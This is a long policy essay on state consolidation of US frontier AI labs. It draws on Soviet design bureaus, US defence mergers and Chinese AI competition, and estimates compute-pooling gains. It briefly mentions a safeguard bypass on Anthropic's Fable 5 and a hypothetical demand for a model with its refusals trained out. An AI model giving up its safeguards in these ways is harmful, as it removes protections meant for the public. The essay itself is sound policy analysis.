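# Would putting frontier AI labs under the state speed development or weaken safety?

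## What state consolidation of AI labs would mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI and Meta some way behind. All are in the private sector, and each largely decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it.

State consolidation means bringing several frontier AI labs under government control, reducing the number of independent teams, or, often, both. Some supporters expect a national effort to guard its secrets better and take fewer risks than competing companies. Critics expect a slower programme that concentrates too much power in the government. No government has yet merged rival frontier labs, so most of the evidence comes from other technologies that states thought important enough to intervene in, mainly aircraft, missiles and spacecraft.

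State consolidation of AI labs was for years a subject for scenario writers, but in 2026 it entered ordinary politics. In February the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) threatened to use emergency production powers against Anthropic. In June President Trump and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both voiced support for public ownership of shares in AI companies. By then Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had spent six months telling fellow executives that Washington would nationalize their companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

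### Four things that people run together

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in the policy journal The Cairo Review, argues that defining nationalization as a change of owner is too narrow for AI. It treats nationalization as a continuum, based on who holds the models, who may use them and who has the final say over release. A government can gain much of this control without buying a share.

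One question is who owns the work. An owner collects the profits, appoints the managers and can close the organization. But ownership and control can easily be separate. Boeing's shareholders own the company, but it cannot sell a stealth fighter abroad without the government's approval.

Another question is how many independent teams do the work. Here, a team is independent if it can choose its own design, spend its own budget on it and report a result that its rivals cannot suppress. A state could own ten such teams and let them compete, or own none and still push private companies to merge until two were left.

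Secrecy can also increase without a change of owner, for example when a lab takes on classified contracts that require security clearances. It affects who can steal the lab's work and who can check it.

The last question is whether the regulator is separate from the developer. If one ministry both builds and inspects a system, an inspector who stops the work delays their own minister's project, a conflict an outside inspector would not face.

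The table compares four cases on these dimensions. A design bureau was a Soviet state organisation, led by a chief designer, that designed and prototyped weapons, aircraft or rockets. A prime contractor is the company that holds the main government contract for a system and manages the subcontractors. The starting date of 1993 is the year Pentagon officials told the defence industry to expect mergers.

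| Case | Owner | Independent teams | Secrecy | Regulator separate from developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet design bureaus | The state | Several in most fields, often bitter rivals | Very high, above all in rocketry | No. Ministries ran the bureaus and answered for their schedules |
| US defence contractors after 1993 | Private shareholders | From 51 prime contractors in the early 1990s to 5 | Mixed: classified programmes inside public companies | Partly. The Pentagon inspects and does not build, but it also wants the weapon |
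| Apollo | NASA, a state agency, with private companies building the hardware | One programme, with one main contractor for each large part | Low by Cold War standards | No. NASA judged the safety of its own flights |
| US frontier labs, December 2026 | Private investors and shareholders | About three to five | High on methods, partial on test results | There is no federal licensing body. Labs volunteer models for government testing |

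In the Soviet military case, the state owned everything and kept several teams running, while in the American one it owned almost nothing and let the number of teams collapse. Comparing only these two cases therefore can't separate the effects of ownership from the effects of the number of teams. Apollo was a state programme with a single line of effort, carried out largely in public view. None of the four cases combines state control, a single team and heavy secrecy, as the boldest AI proposals would.

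### Routes to state control

The most direct route is a takeover. Congress could pass a law transferring a lab to the government, and the Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation" for the owners. In late September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Together that is roughly half of what the federal government spends in a year. A president also can't easily bypass Congress. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. However, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, works from the assumption in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier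 AI Lab?* that legal obstacles shrink when a government is frightened enough.

The Defense Production Act is a gentler tool. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the president could steer private industry towards national defence. Its best-known power lets the government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. The act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Later presidents used the act for medical supplies during Covid and for strategic minerals. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

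The Department of War then clashed with Anthropic, which had already put its model Claude into government and classified systems on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military use. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that defence buyers use to keep a supplier out of military systems. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second that it should not use it.

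It is doubtful that the act could have worked. A priority order works well for a product that a company already makes. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, so jhallard imagines a next round in which the department demands a version with the refusals trained out. No such product exists, and officials would struggle to specify it. In this scenario, the government wins in court, but staff work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior alignment researchers resign. Investors lower their valuation of the company, the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats, and clearance rules split the workforce. Washington ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment by someone with an insider's sympathies, and no lab has gone through it. But it describes how coercion could slow a lab without anyone openly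 defying an order, and the February dispute shows that its first step is realistic.

Equity stakes give the state a financial interest in a company and sometimes votes. By the Cato Institute's count, the Trump administration already holds some kind of stake in roughly 20 companies, including Intel. On 2 June 2026 Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to ordinary Americans. According to Ma in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026), Sanders also wanted the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm the public.

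Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes too. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. The administration was discussing a milder version than the Sanders bill, in which companies would hand over some shares voluntarily and households might receive the returns as dividends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Lichtenberg called such a stake "a bailout in a blazer", and OpenAI has its own reasons to want the Treasury as a shareholder, since its internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026.

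A government stake in the labs would not change the number of teams, at least at first. The reported terms of the Sanders bill would not merge the companies. But a fund with half the shares in every leading lab could vote to combine them or slow them all down together, a power no single investor has today.

A single government project would change who owns the labs, how many there are and how secret their work is. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast one in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He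 did not think the state had to own the project, which could be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, modelled on the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Aschenbrenner argued for a government project because private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, chief executives should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and companies racing one another would skimp on safety at the worst moment. But he was not confident a government project would be competent either. The history he cites is discouraging. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 from Washington's first uranium committee, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that official sluggishness had delayed the atomic bomb project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true. By December 2026, Washington had become alarmed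 roughly when he predicted, but the labs were still separate companies in fierce competition.

Soft nationalization is the slower alternative, in which the state gains control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and emergency powers without taking the labs over. The Cairo Review article describes how this might happen in the United States. The government would first require model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of computing clusters. It would then require permission for some activities, such as releasing a model with dangerous cyber skills. Next, it would draw the labs into its own operations through classified development, dependence on defence contracts and priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or there was a crisis. Several events could speed up the process: a model crossing a widely recognised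 danger threshold, officials discovering a major training run too late, heavy military reliance on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

The article predicts a regime like the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. If that is right, the American contractors in the table are a better guide to what is coming than the Soviet bureaus.

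### Where US policy stands

The US government has so far requested access to AI models without requiring it. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their most cyber-capable models for government testing in the 30 days before release. The order forbids officials to interpret it as a licensing or clearance requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported. It also does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In practice, access may already be less voluntary than the order states, as several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and consultation before any major launch.

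In mid-2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, on the ground that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, whose predecessor Anthropic had judged too capable at hacking for general release. Anthropic said that officials gave no specifics and that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly raised the alarm. No statute specified who should decide, so a cloud provider, a lab, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised. This is the clearest case yet of the government holding back a commercial model without owning any part of the company.

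Meanwhile, intelligence agencies were starting to use frontier AI. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports in June. That is operational integration in the stages above, and it came before the government had any settled power to demand information. In practice, the stages overlap more than the sequence suggests.

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so official American documents that mention "super intelligence" may now mean any AI system. The same day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact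 "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as "a start". Basu reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, ending around 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to a White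 House account, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

So the ownership and number of the labs have not changed, but who regulates them is changing. Emil Michael, an undersecretary in the department that fought Anthropic in February, is building the system through which labs will report breaches and jailbreaks. That puts a leading customer for the models in charge of the warnings about them. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, as Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, but a federal agency with legal powers oversees it, and AI has no equivalent agency yet.

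China is an example of a powerful state that may not want to own its AI labs. The Cairo Review article argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies because it can already pressure them through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. China's AI industry depends on young engineers, private investment and intense competition between cities. A takeover that drove off the best researchers could leave a lab behind its rivals, even with privileged access to state computing. The article calls the Chinese approach "state steering", meaning strong state influence over many competing firms.

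### Who wants nationalization, and who opposes it

The people who want public ownership disagree about when it should happen and what it is for. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants it now and without compensation for the owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and treats taking it from them as a matter of popular sovereignty. Part of his evidence is a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that by his account would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but that looks like the wrong tool under current law, because the act no longer includes a power to requisition property and the Constitution requires compensation in any case.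 His plan would need a new statute and a Supreme Court that interpreted the compensation requirement very differently.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the state should take over the labs if investors give up on them. They think the companies may never earn a steady profit, because frontier models are very expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. Under their proposal, research would move to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, as water and electricity are in many places. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

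Schneier and Sanders would merge the labs as well as nationalize them, because they want scientific cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs", which would save money and energy. They would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let those who object leave. This creates a large risk that the best researchers would go. jhallard thinks a researcher in the top 1% may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th percentile, and can easily move to a rival. But jhallard also observes that many of the best are already rich and care more about mission than salary. That would help the plan if researchers believed in the public lab's mission, and hurt it badly if they did not.

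Sacks objects to the power that consolidation would give the government. He granted in June that the public's anger was understandable, and blamed chief executives who had advertised the dangers of their products without explaining the benefits. But he argued that a government that owned the leading AI systems could use them to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. America might beat China in AI, he said, and end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. This danger does not depend on whether a state lab would be fast or careful, and it would arguably be greater if the lab were both.

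In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argues that state control would hinder innovation. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, in which many firms try different things and most of them fail. If officials co-owned the industry, he argues, they would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and their choices would replace that process. He would address AI's risks and the wealth it creates through general regulation and broad taxes.

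Thierer values the number of independent attempts to develop AI, and state ownership worries him because he expects it to reduce that number. A government that owned half of each of four competing labs but left their research alone would preserve all four attempts. He assumes that no government would leave the research alone.

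## Rival design bureaus inside the Soviet state

The Soviet record supports Thierer's expectation that a state owner would meddle in research, but not his expectation that it would end up with fewer independent teams. The state owned every aircraft factory and rocket laboratory in the country, yet for about fifty years it paid rival teams to work on the same weapons, while constantly meddling in their work. *The Soviet Weapons Industry*, a CIA overview from the mid-1980s, counted roughly 50 major design bureaus, with 150 to 200 weapons in development between them at any time.

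### How a design bureau worked

A bureau often took the name of its chief designer, such as Andrei Tupolev, Pavel Sukhoi or Alexander Yakovlev. Central institutes did most of the research behind its designs, and separate factories mass-produced the chosen aircraft.

RAND economist Arthur Alexander told a Senate committee in 1971 that the institutes, bureaus and factories all belonged to the aviation ministry but ran separately, according to testimony excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Was the Soviet aircraft industry marked by profit-motive capitalism?* (2021). The separation gave bureaus some security. Alexander found in *The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (1978) that their budgets and staff stayed fairly steady whether or not they had an aircraft in production, while American design teams grew and shrank with their contracts. But the separation also caused friction, because a new model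 disrupted a factory's production run. The designer Oleg Antonov complained that chief designers and factory directors often got along "like cats and dogs", Rebecca Strode reports in *Soviet Design Policy and its Implications for U.S. Combat Aircraft Procurement*.

The defence ministry was the customer and had its own experts. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982) reports that each armed service ran research institutes that kept up with the bureaus' work and managed contracts. The ministry also kept military inspectors permanently inside the factories, paid their wages, and told them to ignore any delay that rejecting a part might cause. Civilian factory inspectors shared in the factory's bonuses and could usually be persuaded to back down. The military inspectors were a partial exception to the Soviet habit of letting one ministry both build and check a product, although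 the defence ministry also wanted the weapons.

Starting a project took a lot of paperwork. Strode lists five authorities that had to approve a technical specification, which took months and sometimes two years. A separate form set out the cost, the timetable and every material the team would need. The ministry rarely allowed changes to either document, even if the research showed that a planned step was pointless. A. Fedoseev, a scientist who defected, called this "the cruelest corset". Above the ministries, the Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the whole arms industry, and once it approved a project, its decision legally bound every organization involved.

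For a military aircraft, the state usually had two or three bureaus develop competing designs as far as flying prototypes, then tested them and chose among them. Designers whose aircraft went into production received money and prestige, which they shared with their staff. The state sometimes dissolved bureaus that kept losing. Alexander told the senators that it was "ironic" how much this resembled profit-driven capitalism.

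### A market for jet engines

The most detailed evidence on how such rivalry began comes from *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004), economic historian Mark Harrison's study of Soviet work on jet propulsion between 1932 and 1946. By the early 1930s propeller aircraft were nearing their limits of speed and height, and nobody knew what would replace them. The candidates included rockets, turbojets (the ancestors of today's airliner engines) and hybrids with piston engines. Expert opinion was little help. In June 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences declared the turbojet infeasible, although a German one had flown in secret the year before.

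Harrison worked from declassified plans, reports and memoranda in three Moscow archives. Officials wrote these papers without knowing which designs would succeed, so they include many failures that the winners' memoirs leave out. He counted 18 major projects, 6 on rocket motors and 12 on jet engines, at about 15 establishments. Adding up the years each project ran gives a total of 76, almost two-thirds of them for jet engines. This measure is rough and understates the variety, because Harrison usually treats one designer's related engines as a single project. He estimates that the whole effort cost no more than about $10 million at wartime American prices, while Germany spent some $2 billion developing the V-2 rocket.

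Harrison calls the arrangement a quasi-market, a market that a state creates among its own agencies. The state sets the rewards, settles disputes and can change the rules at any time. In the Soviet case, the Red Army was the main buyer of research, industrial ministries owned most of the institutes, and designers competed for money. Funding came from several sources, so a designer who failed to convince one official could try another. For example, NII-3, the main rocket institute, planned to spend 11.7 million rubles in 1940, with about half coming from the central state budget, 29% from contracts (mostly with the army) and the rest from its own ministry.

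Designers proposed projects and officials reacted to them, the opposite of how people usually imagine a planned economy. Officials decided to merge or cancel existing projects far more often than they decided to start new ones. Harrison's explanation is that officials did not know what to order. The designers did not know either, but they understood the problem better than the officials paying them.

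Arkhip Lyulka, who designed the first Soviet turbojet, spent years seeking support within this system. He began in 1936 at an institute in Kharkov, where his superiors would not back him and sent him to Moscow. He got a little money there, and in 1938 he met the minister for the defence industry, who offered him facilities in Leningrad. The air force money he was counting on never came, so he wrote to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and proper funding arrived at the end of 1939. Within days of the German invasion in 1941, the state shelved his engine in favour of a rocket fighter, a project that ended in catastrophe in early 1943. Lyulka appealed to Stalin in May 1942 and got his project back, though most such appeals failed.

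Members of the public could apply too. One army file from 1937 holds 51 unsolicited proposals for engines and aircraft, including a heavy aeroplane whose inventor wanted to fill the wings with hydrogen to make it lighter. Established designers cited foreign competition to get money. They asked for funds to catch up when the foreign press reported progress on rockets, and when it reported nothing, they argued that the foreigners must be getting ahead in secret.

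The quasi-market had serious faults. Projects multiplied faster than anyone could staff them, and in May 1942 the director of NII-3 complained that one department had 26 research topics for 10 engineers. Bad projects were also hard to stop. The army paid in instalments so that it could drop projects that went badly, but by the time one looked doubtful, the army had already spent much of the money, and paying a little more to finish could look like the better bargain. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, meaning that the funder cannot commit to cutting off a failing project. Designers knew this, so they had reason to overpromise at the start.

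Officials called the duplication "parallelism" and usually responded by merging teams. Ministries believed that larger research units were more efficient but seldom checked whether they were, and Harrison doubts that the savings always existed. People who argued for a merger often hoped to run the merged unit. At the end of 1937 scientists at a geophysics institute urged Molotov to concentrate jet research in KB-7, a small army bureau. Asked to comment, the head of NII-3 wrote that his own, much larger institute should be the centre. The air force and the defence industry agreed with him, and KB-7 closed at the end of 1939. It had produced no usable weapon in three years, but the army had set it up to develop liquid-fuelled rockets, a long-term project that was never meant to give quick results.

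### How the state closed the market

In 1944 Germany sent jet fighters into combat and fired jet-powered missiles and large rockets at London. Soviet officials no longer needed designers to tell them whether jet propulsion worked or which approach was best, so between 1944 and 1946 they took back control from the designers.

In February 1944 Stalin's war cabinet ordered a new effort on jets, and a decree in May assigned specific engines and aircraft to named designers. In early 1946 Stalin ordered the arrest of leaders of the air force and the aircraft industry. He had decided that the country was behind in aircraft because there was too little competition. In his view, the air force had become too friendly with a few favoured bureaus, whose monopolies had made them complacent. That March the new aviation minister, Mikhail Khrunichev, told designers that the state would stop paying for projects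 just to learn that they were pointless. The designer Sergei Ilyushin agreed, saying that the industry should stop treating design bureaus as "free" organizations that answered to nobody when a design failed.

By 1947 the aviation ministry's plan for experimental engines listed 48 projects, each with the government decree that authorized it, the performance it had to reach and the date by which the designer had to hand it over for testing. Several bureaus still worked on similar problems and competed in state contests, but designers could no longer choose which problem to work on. Under the definition of an independent team given earlier, the bureaus kept their separate budgets but lost much of their choice of design.

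This probably made sense for a few years, because there was now a proven engine to copy. The Soviet Union took German engines and brought nearly 3,000 German specialists east, and in 1946 Britain agreed to sell it 55 Rolls-Royce jet engines. Soviet engineers put the larger Rolls-Royce model into the MiG-15, the country's first mass-produced jet fighter. In 1945, Lyulka's own turbojet was about as far along as the British inventor Frank Whittle's had been in 1939. It flew in a Sukhoi fighter in 1947.

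Harrison thinks that the quasi-market worked on the whole, because Soviet weapons designers kept up with the world's best in many fields. Jet propulsion is a weaker case. After fourteen years and 18 projects, the first successful Soviet jets flew with foreign engines. But the projects cost very little, and one of them gave the country its own jet-engine team under Lyulka, whose later AL-7 engine powered about eight types of aircraft. Nobody can know whether a single well-funded team would have done better. It might have chosen the turbojet early, or the rocket fighter, as Stalin's government did in 1941.

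### The promise that a ruler cannot make

Harrison was also puzzled that the designers had bothered to invent anything. A ruler who stands above the law has trouble making credible promises. He may sincerely want to leave a decision to specialists because they know more than he does, but nothing stops him from seizing the result if it proves valuable or cancelling the project if it disappoints him. His subordinates can foresee this, so it makes sense for them to put their effort into whatever brings rewards soon, such as lobbying and bonuses, and to avoid a ten-year project whose rewards someone else may collect. This commitment problem does damage even if the ruler never intervenes.

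Soviet designers had good reason to fear losing their funding or their freedom. In 1938 the army agreed on a plan for the next year's ammunition research. When it came to sign the contracts, it dropped 40 million of the 52.5 million rubles it had promised, which left two institutes with no funding. In the same years the police arrested many designers, and the security service ran some bureaus as prisons.

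Harrison concludes that designers worked for a reputation among other engineers for having been first, which the state did not hand out. Some took risks to protect it. A designer of steam turbines defied a minister's order to share his progress with rivals. The gas-turbine pioneer Vladimir Uvarov told naval engineers that his work was too secret for them to see. Once Germany and Britain had solved the main problems, Soviet designers could no longer be first, and the state had to pay them far more. The prizes for the best new aircraft included 700,000 rubles for the chief designer, a luxury car and an Order of Lenin. Lyulka's personal award in 1948 was about 100 times his monthly pay two years earlier.

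This account is persuasive, but it overstates how secure a designer's reputation was. NII-3's director took public credit for the Katyusha rocket launcher after the police had shot its real designer. The state also kept the name of Sergei Korolev, who launched the first satellite, secret until he died. When the Nobel committee asked who was responsible for Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev credited the whole Soviet people (Peterson, *The Genius Who Launched the First Space Program*, 2024). Korolev kept working, so perhaps the respect of the few hundred people who did know was enough for him.

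If Harrison is right, a state AI lab at the frontier could get a lot of effort from researchers who want to be first, provided their peers could find out what they had done. A lab that was catching up would have to pay much more, and a lab that classified everything might have to as well. The commitment problem should be milder in the United States than it was under Stalin, because American courts can hold the government to a contract, and the Supreme Court stopped Truman from keeping the steel mills he had seized. But a government that also wrote the security rules, allocated the computing power and bought most of the output could still legally go back on its promises in many ways.

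### Fighters after the war

Competition between fighter designers was already official policy before the war. In 1939 and 1940 the government told more than twenty designers to come up with two or three basic types of aircraft, and contests remained the rule for decades.

The rival bureaus' greatest benefit was that the state could compare real aircraft. Before choosing a wing for the MiG-21, which became the standard Soviet fighter of the 1960s, the air force evaluated 25 aircraft with swept wings and 25 with triangular delta wings. It chose the delta. Both versions came from the Mikoyan bureau, so some of the useful variety came from within a single team. Alexander thought that having a working prototype made it easier to decide on production than under the American practice, in which officials promoted "a plan instead of a product". The steady run of prototypes also kept designers in practice.

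Rivalry also protected the state from its own bad decisions. In 1951 Stalin told Yakovlev to stop designing new fighters, because the MiG-15 was good and the country only needed to improve it. Yakovlev feared that his staff would lose faith in him, and that the country would soon fall behind if all experimental work went into improving existing aircraft. He started a new fighter anyway, with an improved engine by Alexander Mikulin. Stalin was impressed and ordered Mikoyan to put the same engine into an interceptor, which became the MiG-19. This account comes from Yakovlev's memoirs, so it probably favors him. Still, Stalin's order would have been more likely to hold if Mikoyan's bureau had been the only one.

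The rocket industry is a similar example. Korolev's bureau dominated the early space programme, while Valentin Glushko and Vladimir Chelomey ran rival organizations. After Korolev died in 1966, his successor struggled, most visibly with the N-1 Moon rocket. Chelomey moved into space stations, and smaller bureaus took over the exploration of the Moon and Venus. Peterson argues that replacing a failing institution with a rival kept the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in space stations and in the study of Venus. But the same rivals had helped cause the failure by refusing to cooperate with Korolev.

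Rivalry cost the state money, because it sometimes failed to choose between competing models and put both into production. Time's *The Soviets* noted that the country had six types of interceptor jet but few kinds of shoes. The competition was also less fair because connections mattered. Artem Mikoyan's brother Anastas sat in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and Time's *Russia's Top Aircraft Designers* mentioned that critics had twice accused Artem of using "capitalist tactics" to promote his own aircraft. By one account that Harrison cites, the state adopted Sukhoi's designs only after Sukhoi took on a partner who knew how to handle the military and the party.

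A less obvious drawback was that designers were cautious. Every bureau had the same customer, and designers believed that an aircraft resembling earlier winners had a better chance. They also feared failure, because under Stalin a mistake could mean prison. Several teams could therefore produce versions of the same safe idea. Alexander found that the biggest changes, such as the first jet fighters and heavy helicopters, came only after the party leadership pushed for them. Similarly, a government that kept four AI labs but was the only buyer for all of them might preserve fewer than four distinct approaches.

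Competition also seems to have weakened as aircraft grew more expensive. By Strode's figures, 37% of known prototypes went into production in the late 1940s, 57% in the late 1950s and 50% in the first half of the 1960s. She suggests the state found it harder to abandon a design after spending so much on it. Her data are incomplete, and the rise could also mean designers had learned what the air force wanted.

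Rivalry deserves only some of the credit for Soviet weapons. In his 1990 review of the whole system, *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, Alexander gave four reasons why the arms industry did so much better than Soviet civilian industry. It received enormous resources, it had first call on scarce supplies, its customer could refuse bad work, and its designers had learned to work around the weaknesses of the economy. He did not list competition between bureaus separately, although the contests must have made it easier for the customer to refuse bad work. By the 1980s even these advantages were failing, because modern weapons depended on electronics from many suppliers, and rivalry between aircraft designers could not make up for a weak microelectronics industry.

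### One aircraft company

The fighter rivalry continued only briefly after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1990s the Russian air force almost stopped buying aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's 2002 *Russian Fighter Aircraft Industrial Base* described Sukhoi and Mikoyan as trying to survive on exports and civilian work, with limited success. Many analysts doubted that Russia could support both for much longer, and it was unclear which would survive a merger.

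In 2002 the government picked Sukhoi to design Russia's next fighter, a stealth aircraft now called the Su-57. In February 2006 Vladimir Putin signed a decree that combined Sukhoi, Mikoyan, Ilyushin, Tupolev and other firms into one state-controlled holding, the United Aircraft Corporation. Sukhoi's chief, Mikhail Pogosyan, took charge of Mikoyan's company in 2008 and of the whole corporation in 2011. In 2022 the corporation absorbed Sukhoi and Mikoyan, which ceased to exist as separate companies.

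The Su-57 first flew in 2010, and the air force received its first production aircraft at the end of 2020, eighteen years after Sukhoi won the design contest. The merger was probably not the main cause of the delay, because money was short throughout and Sukhoi had won four years before the merger. But the loss of a rival left the air force with no competing stealth fighter in flight testing when the Su-57 ran late, and it went on buying improved versions of Soviet-era designs.

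### China's AI companies

China's AI industry is a present-day example of fierce competition under a powerful state. Unlike the Soviet design bureaus, most of its companies are privately owned. They also sell to a very large number of customers, whereas a Soviet fighter designer had one. But the state can intervene at any time, so the commitment problem applies to them too.

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), by former CIA analyst David Lin, describes the competition among China's roughly 5,100 AI firms. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek later permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. Companies offer millions to lure away one another's researchers. More than thirty provincial governments back AI companies of their own choosing, and Anhui's development plan gives competition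 with other regions as its reason for investing. Chinese commentators call this exhausting rivalry *neijuan*, or involution.

China's AI industry resembles Soviet aviation in that several public bodies fund competing teams and the central government complains about waste. In 2025 Beijing launched a campaign to make firms in AI and other industries compete on quality rather than price. Lin thinks the price wars push companies to make models cheap and efficient and to do less long-term basic research. However, he also credits competition, along with American limits on chip exports, for China's success with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

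Beijing has alternately loosened and tightened its control over tech companies. In 2020 it cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion share sale after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators. When AI began to grow quickly, regulators softened their proposed rules under pressure from the industry, and founders had more freedom. The state then tightened control again. By June 2026 DeepSeek, which had once avoided outside money to stay independent, was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Lin attributes this mainly to DeepSeek's need for computing power. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, four months after the deal.

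Chinese founders now have to assume, as Soviet designers did, that success will attract state involvement. So far this has not reduced competition much, perhaps because the potential profits are so large and a company can grow a great deal before Beijing takes an interest. Lin worries that Washington could weaken that competition by imposing the same sanctions on every Chinese AI firm, regardless of its ties to the government. This would push independent firms towards the state and help Beijing consolidate the industry.

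## Does pooling resources speed development?

Soviet officials complained about parallelism, or duplicated research, and supporters of a single American AI project make a similar complaint about the frontier labs. They say each lab holds a fraction of the country's best chips and uses much of that share for the same research as its rivals. A merged lab would have all the chips and could do the research once, so it ought to move faster than any lab does now.

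### Four labs' chips in one place

AI labs use computing power, or compute, to run experiments that test ideas, to run AI models that now do part of the research, and to train the final product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these uses separately. A shortage of compute for any of them could slow progress, and a merged lab would have more for all of them.

To estimate the gain from pooling, suppose that a lab's pace of progress is proportional to its compute raised to a power k. If k is 0, extra compute does nothing, and if k is 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace. Merging four equal labs would give the new lab four times the compute of each old one, so it would move 4^k times as fast, or twice as fast if k is 0.5. This assumes that all four labs' chips go into one research programme, that the combined staff get as much done as one lab's staff did before,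 and that nothing else changes.

Nobody has measured k well. Ryan Greenblatt offered a guess in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. His formula multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45, and he thought compute exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible. Merging four labs would then make research 1.9 times as fast, or 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast across his range. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) gives labour and compute equal weight, which makes the factor 2.

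Research is only part of what makes new models better. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to bigger training runs. A merger would enlarge those runs once, and they would then grow at the old rate. If only research speeds up, the merged lab's overall pace rises by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. That advantage would shrink, because the lab would use up the easier ideas sooner and each further gain would take more work. If each lab's compute was going to triple every year anyway, the merger would immediately give the new lab the compute that each old lab would have had in about fifteen months.

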